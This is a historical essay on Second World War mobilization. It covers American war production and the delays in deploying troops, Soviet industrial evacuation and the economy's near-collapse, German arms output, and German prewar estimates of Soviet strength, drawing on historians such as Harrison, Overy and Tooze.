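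Wilson's case is strongest on who paid and who took the risk. Chrysler's engineers worked in a publicly financed tank factory, partly with tools the government had helped them obtain. Alcoa expanded when the public bore the risk. Even some celebrated newcomers depended on the government, as Richard Reynolds did when he entered the aluminium industry with a federal loan. The carmakers gave up their most profitable business only when the government forbade it.

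Landon-Lane and Rockoff draw on both sides. They compare 1942 to the California gold rush because the government offered such good prices for arms and arms factories that firms and workers hurried to supply them. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. On this account, public money mattered a great deal and detailed control of production much less. Herman himself gives some credit to the Controlled Materials Plan, so the two camps are closer than their titles suggest.

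The gold-rush comparison fits Alcoa and the new shipbuilders, but high prices had not been enough to stop car production in 1941. The order of events supports Wilson's account of why output grew when it did, since large-scale production of tanks, ammunition and aluminium followed public finance, and full use of the car industry followed a government ban. Herman's evidence better explains why the factories became so productive once they opened. Kuznets estimated that in the first half of 1943 American war industries were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939, so managers and workers still had much to improve after the government had provided the buildings.

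## Why did American forces arrive later than American weapons?

American war production peaked in November 1943. At the end of that year, 60 of the Army's 90 divisions were still in the United States, according to *Strategic Inventory*, a chapter of the Army's official history. A division, the Army's basic large fighting unit, had about 15,000 men and took about a year to train. It then needed ships to carry it, ports to receive it, a constant flow of supplies and a campaign to join. The Allies did not finally commit themselves to invading France until late 1943.

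In 1939 the Army had fewer than 200,000 men. Gropman describes manoeuvres that year and the next in which soldiers carried broomsticks for rifles and used trucks as tanks. By August 1941 the Army had 34 divisions and was large enough to hold manoeuvres with some 900,000 troops that summer and autumn, but General George Marshall, its chief of staff, called this force "partially equipped" in his *Biennial Reports*.

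### The Victory Program

In the spring of 1941, officials responsible for arms production wanted to know how much the services would eventually need, because manufacturers were reluctant to expand for one small order after another. On 18 April, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, asked for a decision on the production needed for victory. President Roosevelt did not act until 9 July, when he used some of Patterson's wording to ask the War and Navy Departments for "the overall production requirements required to defeat our potential enemies". The official history's chapter *The Victory Program* finds no ready explanation for the 12-week delay.

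Major Albert Wedemeyer, of the War Department's War Plans Division, led the work on the Army's estimate and finished it in September. He could not say how many tanks the Army needed until he knew how many divisions it would have, and that depended on a strategy for a war the country had not entered. The chapter *Strategic Estimates* in Charles Kirkpatrick's history of the plan describes how Wedemeyer worked from war aims to weapons.

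1. He found no official statement of war aims, so he wrote one himself and the Secretary of War approved it. The United States would fight beside Britain, defeat Germany first and deny Japan undisputed control of the western Pacific.
2. He read histories of earlier wars and concluded that a country could put about 10 per cent of its people into uniform without serious harm to its economy. For the United States, with about 140 million people, that meant 14 million at most and more probably 12 million.
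3. He set aside about 4 million for the Navy. His final figure for the Army was 8,795,658, including 2.05 million for its air forces.
4. He divided the ground troops into divisions and supporting units.
5. The Army's supply staff calculated the equipment that this force would need.

John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, was puzzled that the planners considered soldiers first and weapons last. General Leonard Gerow, the head of War Plans, warned him against assuming that the United States could beat Germany "by simply outproducing her". Gerow wrote that a hundred thousand aircraft would be of little value without trained personnel, airfields in the theatre and ships to supply the squadrons.

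Wedemeyer also estimated that the Axis would have 400 to 500 divisions in Europe by mid-1943. By the usual rule that an attacker needs twice the defender's strength, the Allies would need about 25 million men. He assumed that Germany would have defeated the Soviet Union by then, and the United States and Britain could not raise that many men on their own. He therefore planned the largest army the United States could spare and relied on tanks and air power to make up the difference.

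In June 1941, before doing the detailed calculations, the planners assumed that American forces could not be ready for extensive operations before 1 July 1943. They had good reasons for choosing this date. The Army had to build camps before it could fill them, and it could not call up the workers who were building them. Even in the autumn of 1941, no more than 15 per cent of American industrial capacity was devoted to defence. The necessary ships would take about two years to build. The date was a reasonable estimate of when troops would be trained, since the 38 divisions formed in 1942 would finish their year of training during 1943. But it was a poor guide to when they would reach the main theatre. At the end of July 1943, only one American division was in Britain.

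### From 215 divisions to 90

The plan called for 215 divisions. Kirkpatrick compares them with the army of 1945 in another chapter, *Assessments*.

| Type of division | Planned in 1941 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 54 | 66 |
| Armoured | 61 | 16 |
| Airborne | 7 | 5 |
| Cavalry | 4 | 2 |
| Mountain | 10 | 1 |
| Mechanized | 61 | 0 |
| Others, mainly for defending the Americas and outlying possessions | 18 | 0 |
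| Total | 215 | 90 |

The official histories differ slightly on the totals. Matloff's *The 90-Division Gamble* gives 213 planned divisions and 89 at the end of the war, after the Army had disbanded one in North Africa.

The figure of 215 divisions is misleading as a forecast because Wedemeyer put 142 of them in a reserve that the Army would activate only if needed. *Detailed Planning*, the chapter with his full breakdown, shows 3 million men for that reserve, or about 21,000 per division. He estimated that a division and its support required 30,000, so he did not have enough men for the reserve he described.

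Even 30,000 men per division was far too low. Wedemeyer used a staff ratio of one support soldier for every man in a division, which might have suited the First World War, when the Army had one vehicle for every 37 soldiers. By 1945 it had one for every 4.3, and needed many more men to fuel and repair them. Kirkpatrick puts the real requirement at about 60,000 men per division worldwide. At the end of 1943, the Army had 5.2 million men in its ground combat and service branches, or nearly 58,000 for each of its 90 divisions, which supports his estimate. At 60,000 each, the 6.7 million ground troops in the plan would have made about 112 divisions. Most of the gap between the 215 divisions planned and the 90 raised was therefore a planning error, and the rest came from cuts that Army leaders chose later.

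American planners were slow to accept a limit on the size of the armed forces. In September 1942 one staff estimate reached 350 divisions, partly because planners had added the needs of the war against Japan to those of the war against Germany. Late that year manpower officials warned that the armed forces could not exceed 10.5 million, or 7.8 per cent of the population, without seriously disrupting the economy. Germany and Britain already had larger shares of their people in uniform, 10.9 and 8.2 per cent, but American factories had to arm much of the coalition as well as American forces.

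In January 1943 the Army cut its year-end target to 100 divisions. In June a committee under Colonel Ray Maddocks recommended stopping for the year at the 88 divisions the Army had already activated. The Soviet army had shown that it could check the Germans, and the Allies had a good prospect of controlling the air over Europe, so the worst case assumed in the 1941 plan no longer applied. Two light divisions brought the total to 90 in August. The Army planned to form 15 more in 1944 but dropped them because it was short of men for supply units and for its new B-29 bombers.

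Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, doubted that 90 divisions would be enough. In May 1944 he warned Marshall that the invasion of France could end in stalemate by November, with few fresh divisions left at home to break it. Marshall replied that he was counting on air superiority, Soviet numbers and the quality of American units. When the Germans attacked in the Ardennes that December, the Army had to commit every division remaining in the United States, and the last left in February 1945. Matloff leaves open whether the decision to stop at 90 was a lucky gamble or an accurate forecast. It looks more like a gamble on the Soviet army, because Matloff doubts that 90 divisions could have succeeded if Soviet and other Allied ground forces had not held.

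### Divisions at home and overseas

The next table compares the growth of the Army with Goldsmith's figures for American munitions output. The 1942 and 1943 Army figures come from *Strategic Inventory*, whose series begins at the end of 1942, and the 1944 division counts come from Matloff.

| Date | Army strength (millions) | Divisions formed | Divisions overseas | Munitions output for the year ($ billion) |
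|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1941 | – | 33 to 36 | Garrisons only | 4.5 |
| End of 1942 | 5.4 | 74 | 17 | 20 |
| End of 1943 | 7.5 | 90 | 30 | 38 |
| September 1944 | 7.7 (in March) | 89 | 61, with 4 more on the way | 42 |

By the end of 1943, American factories had made about 60 per cent of the munitions they would make between 1940 and 1944, but the Army had sent overseas only a third of the divisions it eventually deployed. Annual output in 1943 was already 90 per cent of the 1944 level, but comparing that figure with the share of divisions deployed exaggerates the lag, because output is a yearly flow and divisions accumulate.

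The air forces deployed faster than the ground forces. At the end of 1943, 136 of the Army's 220 air groups were overseas, compared with 30 of its 90 divisions. Aircraft made up much of the munitions total, so counting only divisions makes American power seem to have arrived later than it did.

Not all the divisions at home were ready to leave. Many were short of men because the Army had taken soldiers from newer divisions to replace losses in older ones, and some were short of equipment. But the Army shipped only 13 divisions overseas in 1943, down from 17 in 1942, when it had far fewer to send. *Strategic Inventory* attributes the decline to shipping, crowded ports and the lack of an agreed strategy.

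The deployment figures suggest that strategy mattered a great deal. In March 1943 planners expected to have 2.26 million soldiers deployed against Germany and Japan by the end of the year, and the Army deployed 2.33 million. But there were about 260,000 fewer than planned in Britain, and well over 100,000 more in both the Mediterranean and the war against Japan. Marshall and his staff had wanted to invade France in 1943, but lost the argument when the Allies chose to land in North Africa first. Hacker (2025), in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet*, says that the United States deliberately delayed its most intense campaigns so that its industry could take effect. The delay did give industry more time, but the Army's leaders had not planned it for that purpose.

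### Ships

In mid-1941 almost all of the American merchant fleet was in ordinary commercial use. The War Plans Division thought about 855,000 gross tons of shipping could be freed for an expedition, enough to move 50,000 men with their equipment and 90 days' supplies. Wedemeyer later learned that carrying the planned army overseas would take about 1,000 ships and keeping it supplied about 1,500.

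In 1941, the Army's supply staff calculated that planned ship construction would support about 3 million men overseas by July 1943, but could not support 10 million until 1946 unless yards built faster and submarines sank fewer ships. The first estimate was somewhat optimistic, as the Army had 2.6 million men overseas at the end of 1943.

Both conditions then improved. American shipyards built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one simple design, and became more productive with practice. In the spring of 1943 the government gave high priority to destroyer escorts, small warships that protected convoys, and by late summer the submarine threat had eased considerably. With fewer sinkings, more of each month's new ships enlarged the fleet instead of replacing losses. In the first nine months of 1944, the Army sent more divisions overseas than in the previous two years combined.

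Shipping and supply still limited the American build-up in France. Marshall told Stimson in May 1944 that they would hold it to about four divisions a month, so the 59 divisions available for Europe could not all be in use until April 1945. He worried that Germany could move divisions from other fronts faster. Because of the longer distances in the Pacific, every combat division there needed twice as many service troops for transport and supply.

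Scarce shipping also changed the kind of army the United States built. To save cargo space, the Army dropped mechanized divisions, converted its motorized divisions to ordinary infantry and kept many trucks in shared pools.

Landing craft were a separate problem. Production slackened in the summer of 1943 after yards completed the previous year's programme, and the military chiefs did not approve increases until September and October. Because yards needed time to convert, the extra craft could contribute little to the invasion of France. Some historians blame the planners for not ordering more craft earlier, but in August the Allies had still not fully settled which operations the craft were for.

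### Lend-Lease to Britain

Sending weapons to Britain avoided some of this delay. In late 1942 Britain had 3.9 million people in its armed forces, with trained units and bases close to German-occupied Europe. An American tank for a British armoured division had to cross the Atlantic, but the United States did not have to build a camp, train a crew for a year or find room for the crew on a troopship.

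Kirkpatrick reports a 1955 Army staff calculation that Lend-Lease provided enough equipment for about 101 American-type divisions, more than the United States itself raised. The total includes equipment sent to the British Empire, the Soviet Union, France, China and other recipients. About 20 per cent of American war production went to Lend-Lease.

Britain could use American weapons only as long as it had people to operate them. Wedemeyer estimated in September 1941 that Britain could provide at most a million fully equipped and trained troops for a campaign in Europe. In the spring of 1943 an Army committee considered arming more foreign troops in place of Americans, and concluded that equipping countries other than Britain and the Soviet Union would not add much effective manpower or put troops into battle any sooner.

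Military aid to allies left American units short of equipment. Marshall warned in September 1941 that broad promises to allies might "seriously impair the efficiency of our own forces", and he wanted American units to receive modern weapons before large shipments went abroad. Lend-Lease took mostly heavy equipment, including the tanks, artillery and aircraft that new units needed for training. British and Soviet demand for tanks was the main reason the Army formed so few armoured divisions. In 1943 the Army also equipped French divisions in North Africa, which left some of its own divisions at home short of equipment. The training time lost to these shortages is hard to measure because the Army was also taking trained men from the same divisions.

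Lend-Lease left American divisions with fewer weapons for training, but its contracts also assured manufacturers of continuing orders, so an important part of industry was already making arms when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. American divisions would have trained better if every weapon had stayed at home, but until 1944 many of them would still have been waiting to go overseas, while British units could have taken the same weapons into battle.

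## How did the Soviet Union outproduce Germany after losing much of its industry?

The Soviet Union had to arm its army from a shrinking economy. Its gross national product fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942 (Harrison 1998, *The Soviet Union*), or by about 40 per cent on the narrower measure that Soviet statisticians used. Over the same two years, annual tank production rose from 2,800 to 24,700 and annual combat aircraft production from 8,300 to 21,700 (Harrison 2000, *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*). In 1942 Germany controlled most of the continent's industry but made only 6,200 tanks and 11,600 combat aircraft.

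Much of the increase came from factories with prewar experience of mass production. The government kept them running by taking labour, food and materials from nearly everyone else, which brought the economy close to collapse.

### Preparation before 1941

Soviet leaders had been expecting another war and remembered how the First World War had ended for Russia. The government had taken men and horses from the villages, while industry cut back on the textiles and metal goods that peasants wanted in exchange for grain. Peasants kept more of their food, the cities went hungry, and the economy and then the state collapsed. Harrison (2008) argues in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime* that Stalin designed his economic system to prevent this from happening again.

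From 1930 the government forced peasants into collective farms, which let it take its share of the harvest before the farmers took theirs. Millions died in the famine that followed. In wartime, however, the system worked as Stalin had intended. The state took 38 per cent of the grain harvest in 1940 and 47 per cent of a much smaller harvest in 1942, so soldiers and arms workers ate first. Many people in the cities went hungry, but only besieged Leningrad suffered an urban famine. Harrison thinks collectivization helped the war effort on balance, but that is hard to verify because nobody knows how much more food independent farms would have grown.

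Defence took 17 per cent of Soviet national product in 1940, about the same share as in Germany in 1938, although the Soviet population was much poorer. Arms factories' share of industrial investment rose from about 3 per cent in the late 1920s to more than 30 per cent in the plan for 1941. During the 1930s these factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft.

Much of this effort was wasted. The army lost most of those weapons in the first weeks of the war or found that they did not work. Many of the new factories stood in western regions exposed to attack, and nobody had prepared to move them because the army planned to fight only at the frontier.

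The lasting benefit was experience of mass production. Soviet arms workshops had traditionally adjusted approved designs during production, as craftsmen do. This kept interrupting production, and a part from one factory might not fit a weapon from another. In the mid-1930s the government made most arms plants adopt standard, interchangeable parts, despite strong resistance. It also placed defence orders with many civilian factories. Harrison's 1988 article describes these factories as a reserve that could convert to arms production immediately. American educational orders had a similar purpose.

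Britain and the United States built up fewer obsolete weapons than the Soviet Union because they relied more on converting civilian industry when they needed weapons. But conversion takes time, and the Soviet Union had a long land border with German-occupied territory.

### Moving the factories

On the second day of the invasion, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day, he ordered the evacuation of the main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol in Ukraine, and set up a committee to move industry out of the war zone. Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy prime minister, was chiefly responsible for the evacuation. Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, takes these orders as evidence that Stalin was already preparing for the possibility of a deep invasion and a long war, contrary to the common picture of a leader paralysed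 by shock.

The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 enterprises east by the end of 1941, and a smaller wave followed in 1942 as the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. The Urals received nearly half of them, and most of the others ended up in Kazakhstan, central Asia, western Siberia or along the Volga. The railways carried about a million wagonloads. By a rough estimate, as much as an eighth of Soviet industrial assets moved east.

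The Kharkov tractor factory left Ukraine in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, which was unusually quick. Some plants that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

The defence-industry manager Vasilii Emelianov later described how such speed was possible. Stalin sent him to Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, to restart tank production with evacuated equipment. The plant could not make certain turret parts without a heavy press, which would have taken four to six months to install in peacetime. The managers brought in camp beds and food so work could continue without the usual breaks, and the press was running within a fortnight. Soviet memoirs of war production tend to be triumphant, so the fortnight may be an exaggeration.

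Officials had to guess where the front would be, because moving a factory too early sacrificed production and moving it too late meant losing the factory. Stalin ordered the destruction of whatever could not be moved. Thieves looted some of the trains on their way east. The evacuation also did little to replace the Ukrainian mines and steelworks that the arms plants had depended on. The eastern regions were short of power, housing and transport for the arriving factories.

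### More weapons from a smaller economy

Harrison rebuilt the Soviet wartime accounts from archives and production records. The next table uses his estimates of output and employment.

| Sector | Output in 1942 (1940 = 100) | Workers in 1940 (millions) | Workers in 1942 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms industry | 369 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Armed forces | 220 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Civilian industry | 40 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
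| Agriculture | 39 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| Transport and communications | 53 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Construction | 30 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Whole economy | 66 | 86.8 | 54.7 |

The whole-economy row also includes trade and civilian services. Some of the missing workers had joined the army, but many others were living under German occupation.

The Soviet arms industry employed only about 50 percent more people in 1942 than in 1940, but output per worker was 2.3 times as high, partly because people worked longer hours. In engineering and metalworking, output per worker rose to about 2.5 times its 1940 level and output per hour to 1.8 times, which implies that people worked about a third longer.

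These figures leave out the workers who supplied the arms plants and the army with metal, fuel, food and transport. With them included, the number of war workers rose from 9.8 million to 17.3 million. War workers and the armed forces together made up 52 per cent of the working population in 1942.

Arms plants became more productive mainly by making a few designs in very large numbers, which avoided much of the retooling that delayed Ford at Willow Run. Harrison uses data published by Nikolai Voznesensky, the wartime planning chief, to show that the labour needed to build a T-34 medium tank fell by roughly half between 1941 and 1943. The hours needed for the KV heavy tank and the Pe-2 bomber also fell steeply. The archives have since confirmed that these figures were fairly typical, although Voznesensky had an obvious interest in advertising success.

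Production was highly concentrated. Overy reports that three giant factories built two thirds of all Soviet wartime tanks. The aircraft industry combined a core of mass production with many smaller runs. One factory made about 15,000 Il-2 attack aircraft, more than a tenth of all the aircraft the country built in the war. But Harrison counts 70 production runs, and the 62 smallest averaged only 900 aircraft each.

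Falling weapon prices distorted the budget as well as the official munitions index, and a tenfold rise in free-market food prices by 1943 made the distortion worse. The government calculated during the war that defence took 38 per cent of national income in 1942 at current prices but 57 per cent at prewar prices. An outsider who saw only the budget would have badly underestimated how many weapons the factories were making.

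### Replacing the armies

Millions of Soviet soldiers surrendered in the encirclements of 1941 and early 1942. In 1942 the Red Army lost more than three million soldiers killed or captured, about 9,000 a day. Yet the average size of the armed forces rose from 7.1 million in 1941 to 11.3 million in 1942. To replace those losses and still grow by four million, the armed forces must have taken in at least seven million people in about a year.

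The Soviet Union already had conscription when the war began, so the government could quickly call up reservists and recruits and form them into new divisions. Many of these soldiers went into battle with little training and barely knew the units they served in. Soviet divisions could go to the front by rail as soon as their commanders would accept them, while American divisions spent a year in training and had to wait for ships. Much of the Soviet Union's speed therefore came from sending poorly prepared soldiers into battle, which led to very heavy casualties.

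New divisions also needed weapons, so the rise in arms production mattered a great deal in 1942. Harrison estimates that the Soviet Union had about 1.5 times as many soldiers as Germany had on the eastern front that year, but made more than three times as many rifles, machine guns and artillery pieces as Germany did for that front.

The villages supplied many of the recruits. Women's share of collective-farm workers rose from about half in 1941 to nearly three quarters in 1943. The army also took horses and machinery. Vera Ulianova, who worked on a farm near Moscow, recalled eight or ten women harnessing themselves together to pull a plough.

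### How close the economy came to collapse

The war took 61 per cent of national product in 1942, and investment was no longer enough to replace worn-out equipment. Harrison put the fall in total consumption since 1940 at around 60 per cent in his 2008 paper and at half in the chapter he wrote the following year. Because fewer people lived on Soviet-held territory by then, consumption per person fell less, by about 40 per cent. At least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely behind the Soviet lines, a disproportionate number of them in labour camps or in Leningrad. The output of steel, fuel and power was falling so fast that arms factories were in constant danger of having to stop.

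According to Harrison's *The USSR and Total War* (2005), other fairly poor countries that were seriously attacked in the two world wars either lost at once or lost after their economies disintegrated. To explain why the Soviet Union did neither, Harrison uses a model in which each citizen chooses between serving the country and serving himself.

1. Loyal citizens benefit only if the country survives. The more people stop cooperating, the likelier defeat becomes and the less loyalty is worth.
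2. Disloyal citizens can steal food and supplies. The first thieves do well, but as their numbers grow there is less left to steal and a greater risk of punishment.
3. They can also seize land or equipment and hope that the enemy will let them keep it. This becomes more attractive as defeat approaches.

The total reward for disloyalty is therefore high when very few people are disloyal, lower in the middle, and high again when defeat looks certain. At a low level of disloyalty, the rewards for loyalty and disloyalty are equal and the situation is stable. Some people cheat on their rations, as they do in every war, but the war effort continues. The rewards become equal again at a higher level of disloyalty, which Harrison calls the point of collapse. Beyond it, disloyalty brings the greater reward, so each person who gives up gives the next more reason to do the same, and the war effort disintegrates.

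In a rich country such as the United States, these two levels were far apart. The losses of 1941 reduced what Soviet citizens could expect to gain from loyalty and brought the levels close together. If the losses had been slightly greater, the two levels would have met and then disappeared, leaving collapse as the only stable outcome.

Some events of 1941 and 1942 fit this account. In October 1941 crowds in Moscow rioted and looted because they wrongly believed that Stalin had fled. In several places, collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived. The government responded by making disloyalty more dangerous. An order of August 1941 punished the families of soldiers who let themselves be captured, and another of July 1942 placed military police behind the lines to shoot men who retreated without permission. Officials also hid news of defeats, and partly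 for that reason delayed evacuating civilians from Leningrad and Stalingrad.

German policy also made disloyalty less attractive. Hitler intended to enslave or exterminate much of the population and refused to offer Russian peasants anything. But in the north Caucasus the Germans let some collective farms break up, which encouraged people to collaborate. That difference supports Harrison's view that incentives mattered, though the region also had its own national conflicts with Moscow.

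The model explains why small changes might have had large effects in 1942, but it cannot measure how near collapse was. It also assumes that people judged the chance of defeat only by the production available to each side. In October 1941 Muscovites had a more immediate reason to expect defeat, because the German army was approaching the city. Coercion did not always help either, and Harrison suspects that Stalin's terror of the late 1930s created more traitors than it killed.

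The Soviet economy began to recover after the victories at Stalingrad and, in the summer of 1943, Kursk. Harrison thinks better planning in 1943 was more a result of military success than a cause of it, though Stalin later praised the coherence of the war economy.

### What Lend-Lease contributed

Foreign supplies, mostly American Lend-Lease and British aid, were negligible in 1941 but equalled about 5 per cent of Soviet national product in 1942 and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. Soviet war production had already come within 5 per cent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, before the largest deliveries arrived, and the Red Army fought mainly with Soviet-made weapons. Allied aid therefore cannot explain how the country survived 1941 and explains little of the 1942 surge in arms production.

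Aid looks more important when compared with what was left for civilian use. On Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union had about 73 billion rubles' worth of goods and services left after defence in 1942, at 1937 prices, and foreign supplies equalled about a tenth of that. In 1943 the civilian total rose to 91 billion rubles, and foreign supplies equalled a fifth of it. If the government would have spent the same amount on defence without the increase in aid, that increase accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise in the civilian total. More probably, the government would have cut both military and civilian uses.

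The kind of goods the Soviet Union imported also mattered. Before the war, Soviet planners had favoured steel, cement and electric power and neglected communications, which hurt the army in battle. The United States sent large numbers of radios and field telephones and a million miles of telephone cable. The Red Army also came to depend on imported vehicles, fuel and food. Measuring these imports as a percentage of national product understates their value, because the Soviet Union could not quickly have made them itself.

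Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told him several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without Allied aid. The account is second-hand, but Stalin had little reason to exaggerate how much he owed to the capitalist powers. Harrison argues more cautiously that the economy was near collapse in 1942 and would have been nearer without aid. He makes a stronger claim for 1943, that the growth of aid was necessary for the Soviet counteroffensive. Deliveries more than doubled between the two years, which supports this distinction.

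In 1943 the Soviet Union had about 15 per cent of the combined GDP of the three main Allies but 46 per cent of their military personnel. Soviet leaders feared that the Americans would send just enough aid to keep the Red Army fighting while holding back their own troops. American officials feared that Stalin would divert supplies to build up Soviet power after the war. Harrison finds some basis for both fears, though he thinks the aid was clearly worthwhile for the United States because it saved American and British lives.

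### Why German production rose later

German arms production grew throughout the war, but much of the growth came after the Soviet Union had taken the lead. The next table gives Harrison's figures in thousands, with self-propelled guns counted as tanks.

| Weapon | Country | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Soviet Union | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Tanks | Germany | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
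| Combat aircraft | Soviet Union | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Combat aircraft | Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Guns | Soviet Union | 15 | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 |
| Guns | Germany | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 |

These figures give the Soviet Union a four-to-one lead in tanks in 1942. Salavrakos (2016), in *A Re-assessment of the German Armaments Production during World War II*, prefers the German Institute for Military History's count of 9,278 German tanks and armoured vehicles that year, which would reduce the lead to about 2.7 to one. Harrison's 2009 chapter gives a ratio of 1.2 to one for the eastern front, which is probably an error, since neither count supports it.

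Comparing only tank production also exaggerates the Soviet advantage. Goldsmith estimates that total Soviet munitions output was only about 1.4 times Germany's in 1942. As Salavrakos points out, Germany had to arm for a land war against the Soviet Union and for an air and naval war against Britain and the United States. It built 244 submarines in 1942, when the Soviet Union built 19 major naval vessels.

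To compare how quickly countries mobilized, Harrison fitted their war production to an S-shaped curve, y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt)), where y is output as a fraction of its wartime peak, t is time in years from the peak, k is the ceiling that output approaches, a fixes the curve's position in time, and the size of b shows how steeply output rises. The absolute value of b was 1.80 for the United States, 1.32 for the Soviet Union and 1.01 for Britain. Germany's was 0.34, and its fitted ceiling was 569 times its actual peak. A ceiling that high means that German output did not follow the S-shape, but kept rising gradually until 1944 with no early surge.

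Burton Klein (1959) and Alan Milward (1965) thought that Hitler chose this slow growth. They argued that he expected to win a series of short wars with the weapons already available and wanted to spare German civilians the hardships of full mobilization. Milward cited the government's changing priorities as evidence. It favoured the army until the fall of France, then aircraft, then submarines, then weapons for the invasion of the Soviet Union. German factories also generally did not run three shifts a day.

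Overy rejected this explanation. He showed that civilian consumption fell substantially between 1939 and 1941 and that Hitler demanded much more war production in those years. Investment in the arms industry rose from 5.8 billion marks in 1940 to 7.6 billion in 1941. But output per munitions worker fell by a quarter over the same period as consumption, 1939 to 1941, so much of the extra labour was wasted. The aircraft industry's workforce grew by half, but its output of finished aircraft grew by only 15 per cent. Overy blamed poor organization and the armed forces' insistence on many complicated designs that they kept changing.

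Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), also rejects the short-war explanation but doubts that Germany missed an opportunity to produce much more. He emphasizes raw materials and the time needed to build new factories. From September 1939 to June 1940, ammunition and aircraft absorbed 70 per cent of the raw materials. The government then cut ammunition production because it had large stocks of shells. This cut held down total output in 1941 even as factories made more of other weapons. The large investments of those years helped raise output from 1942 to 1944. Tooze accepts that Germany planned its 1941 campaign against the Soviet Union as a lightning war, but according to *Hitler's American dream*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, he sees the campaign's purpose as capturing oil and grain for a later war with Britain and the United States.

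The figures on consumption and investment are hard to reconcile with Milward's view that Germany deliberately held back. Choosing between Overy and Tooze is more difficult. New plant takes time to become productive, so a fall in output per worker during a building boom need not mean bad management. But in 1942 only a tenth of the workers making tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and small arms were on double shifts, which suggests that existing plant could have produced more with enough labour and materials. Between 1941 and 1944 manufacturers also halved the raw material they used per ton of finished weapons. Scarce materials limited German output, as Tooze argues, but factories were wasting a good deal of what they had.

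Harrison reaches a similar view by ruling out other explanations. The two countries had industrial workforces of similar size before the war, and German workers were more productive. Germany gained territory while the Soviet Union lost it, and by 1944 Germany had 3.5 million foreign labourers and prisoners of war in war production. Harrison therefore attributes the Soviet lead to a commitment to mass production. That probably gives mass production too much credit, because the Soviet government also took far more from its civilians than was safe, but the two countries' methods did differ. At the beginning of 1944 Germany was making 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle and 42 types of aircraft, compared with 6 and 18 in the Soviet Union.

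Hitler had tried to change this in December 1941, when the campaign in the east was failing, by ordering the armed forces to simplify their weapons and adapt them for mass production. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, took over the reforms. He later measured his achievements from January and February 1942, when output was unusually low, which made the improvement look more sudden than it was. The armed forces continued to resist simpler designs, and Speer did not reduce the number of aircraft types to five until 1944. The Soviet government had faced much the same resistance from its own arms makers in the mid-1930s.

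## What did German leaders expect of Soviet and American power?

German leaders expected to destroy the Soviet army in one summer, before the Soviet Union could raise another army. They took American industry more seriously, but thought it could not greatly affect the war in Europe before 1942. By then they hoped to hold the grain, oil and metals of the western Soviet Union, so their plans for dealing with the United States depended on a quick victory in the east.

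Much of the best-known evidence comes from generals and ministers who gave their accounts after 1945, when they had good reason to claim that they had warned Hitler. Records from 1940 to 1942 are more reliable, though some of these also have problems. Franz Halder, chief of the Army General Staff, for example, heavily edited his war diary before publishing it.

### Estimates of Soviet strength

Halder began planning an invasion of the Soviet Union in July 1940. According to the US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), he worked from data that Eberhard Kinzel, the head of army intelligence for the east, gave him on 26 July. The first draft called for 100 German divisions. A few days later, he brought in General Erich Marcks, who expected the campaign to last 9 to 17 weeks.

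By 1941 the German generals estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause for resupply. The historian Geoffrey Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* sets out their reasoning. They expected German armoured divisions to trap and destroy the Soviet armies west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers. Intelligence indicated that the Soviet Union had too few reserves to replace those armies, and the generals thought its government would then fall apart. After that, the Germans would only have to occupy as much territory as they wanted.

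Hitler's directive of 18 December 1940 for the invasion of the Soviet Union gave little weight to Soviet industry in the far interior. German forces were to stop on a line from the Volga to Archangel, and the air force could then bomb the factories in the Urals if necessary. The Soviet government later moved much of its evacuated industry to the Urals.

The next table compares German figures with later counts of Soviet strength. The figure of 10,000 tanks comes from a 1937 book by the tank commander Heinz Guderian.

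| | German figure | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet soldiers | 2 million | More than 5 million in June 1941 |
| Soviet divisions | About 200 | About 300 in June 1941, 401 on 1 August |
| Soviet tanks | 10,000 | 23,200 in June 1941, of which about 14,700 were ready for combat |
| Length of the campaign | 11 to 14 weeks | Nearly four years |

The error over divisions had two causes of about equal size. Megargee reports that the Soviet Union formed 144 new divisions by 1 August and lost 46, which left it with 401. So it must have started with about 303, roughly 100 more than the Germans thought. The other 100 or so came from mobilization after the invasion. The Soviet Union called up 5.3 million more men by 1 July. Better intelligence in the spring of 1941 could have found the existing divisions, but to foresee the rest, German planners would have needed to know how fast the Soviet Union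 could call up reservists.

The Germans underestimated the size of the Soviet army but overestimated the number of units near the frontier by 30 to 50 per cent. They therefore thought that most of the army stood within reach of their first attack. If they had been right, a victory near the border would have been decisive. But much of the army was further east, where the Germans could not have trapped it however well they fought.

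These expectations determined how well the Germans equipped the invasion. About 3 million German soldiers, with half a million allies, 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses, were to reach objectives 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres away. The Germans had barely enough men, equipment and ammunition for a short campaign, and almost nothing in reserve for a longer one.

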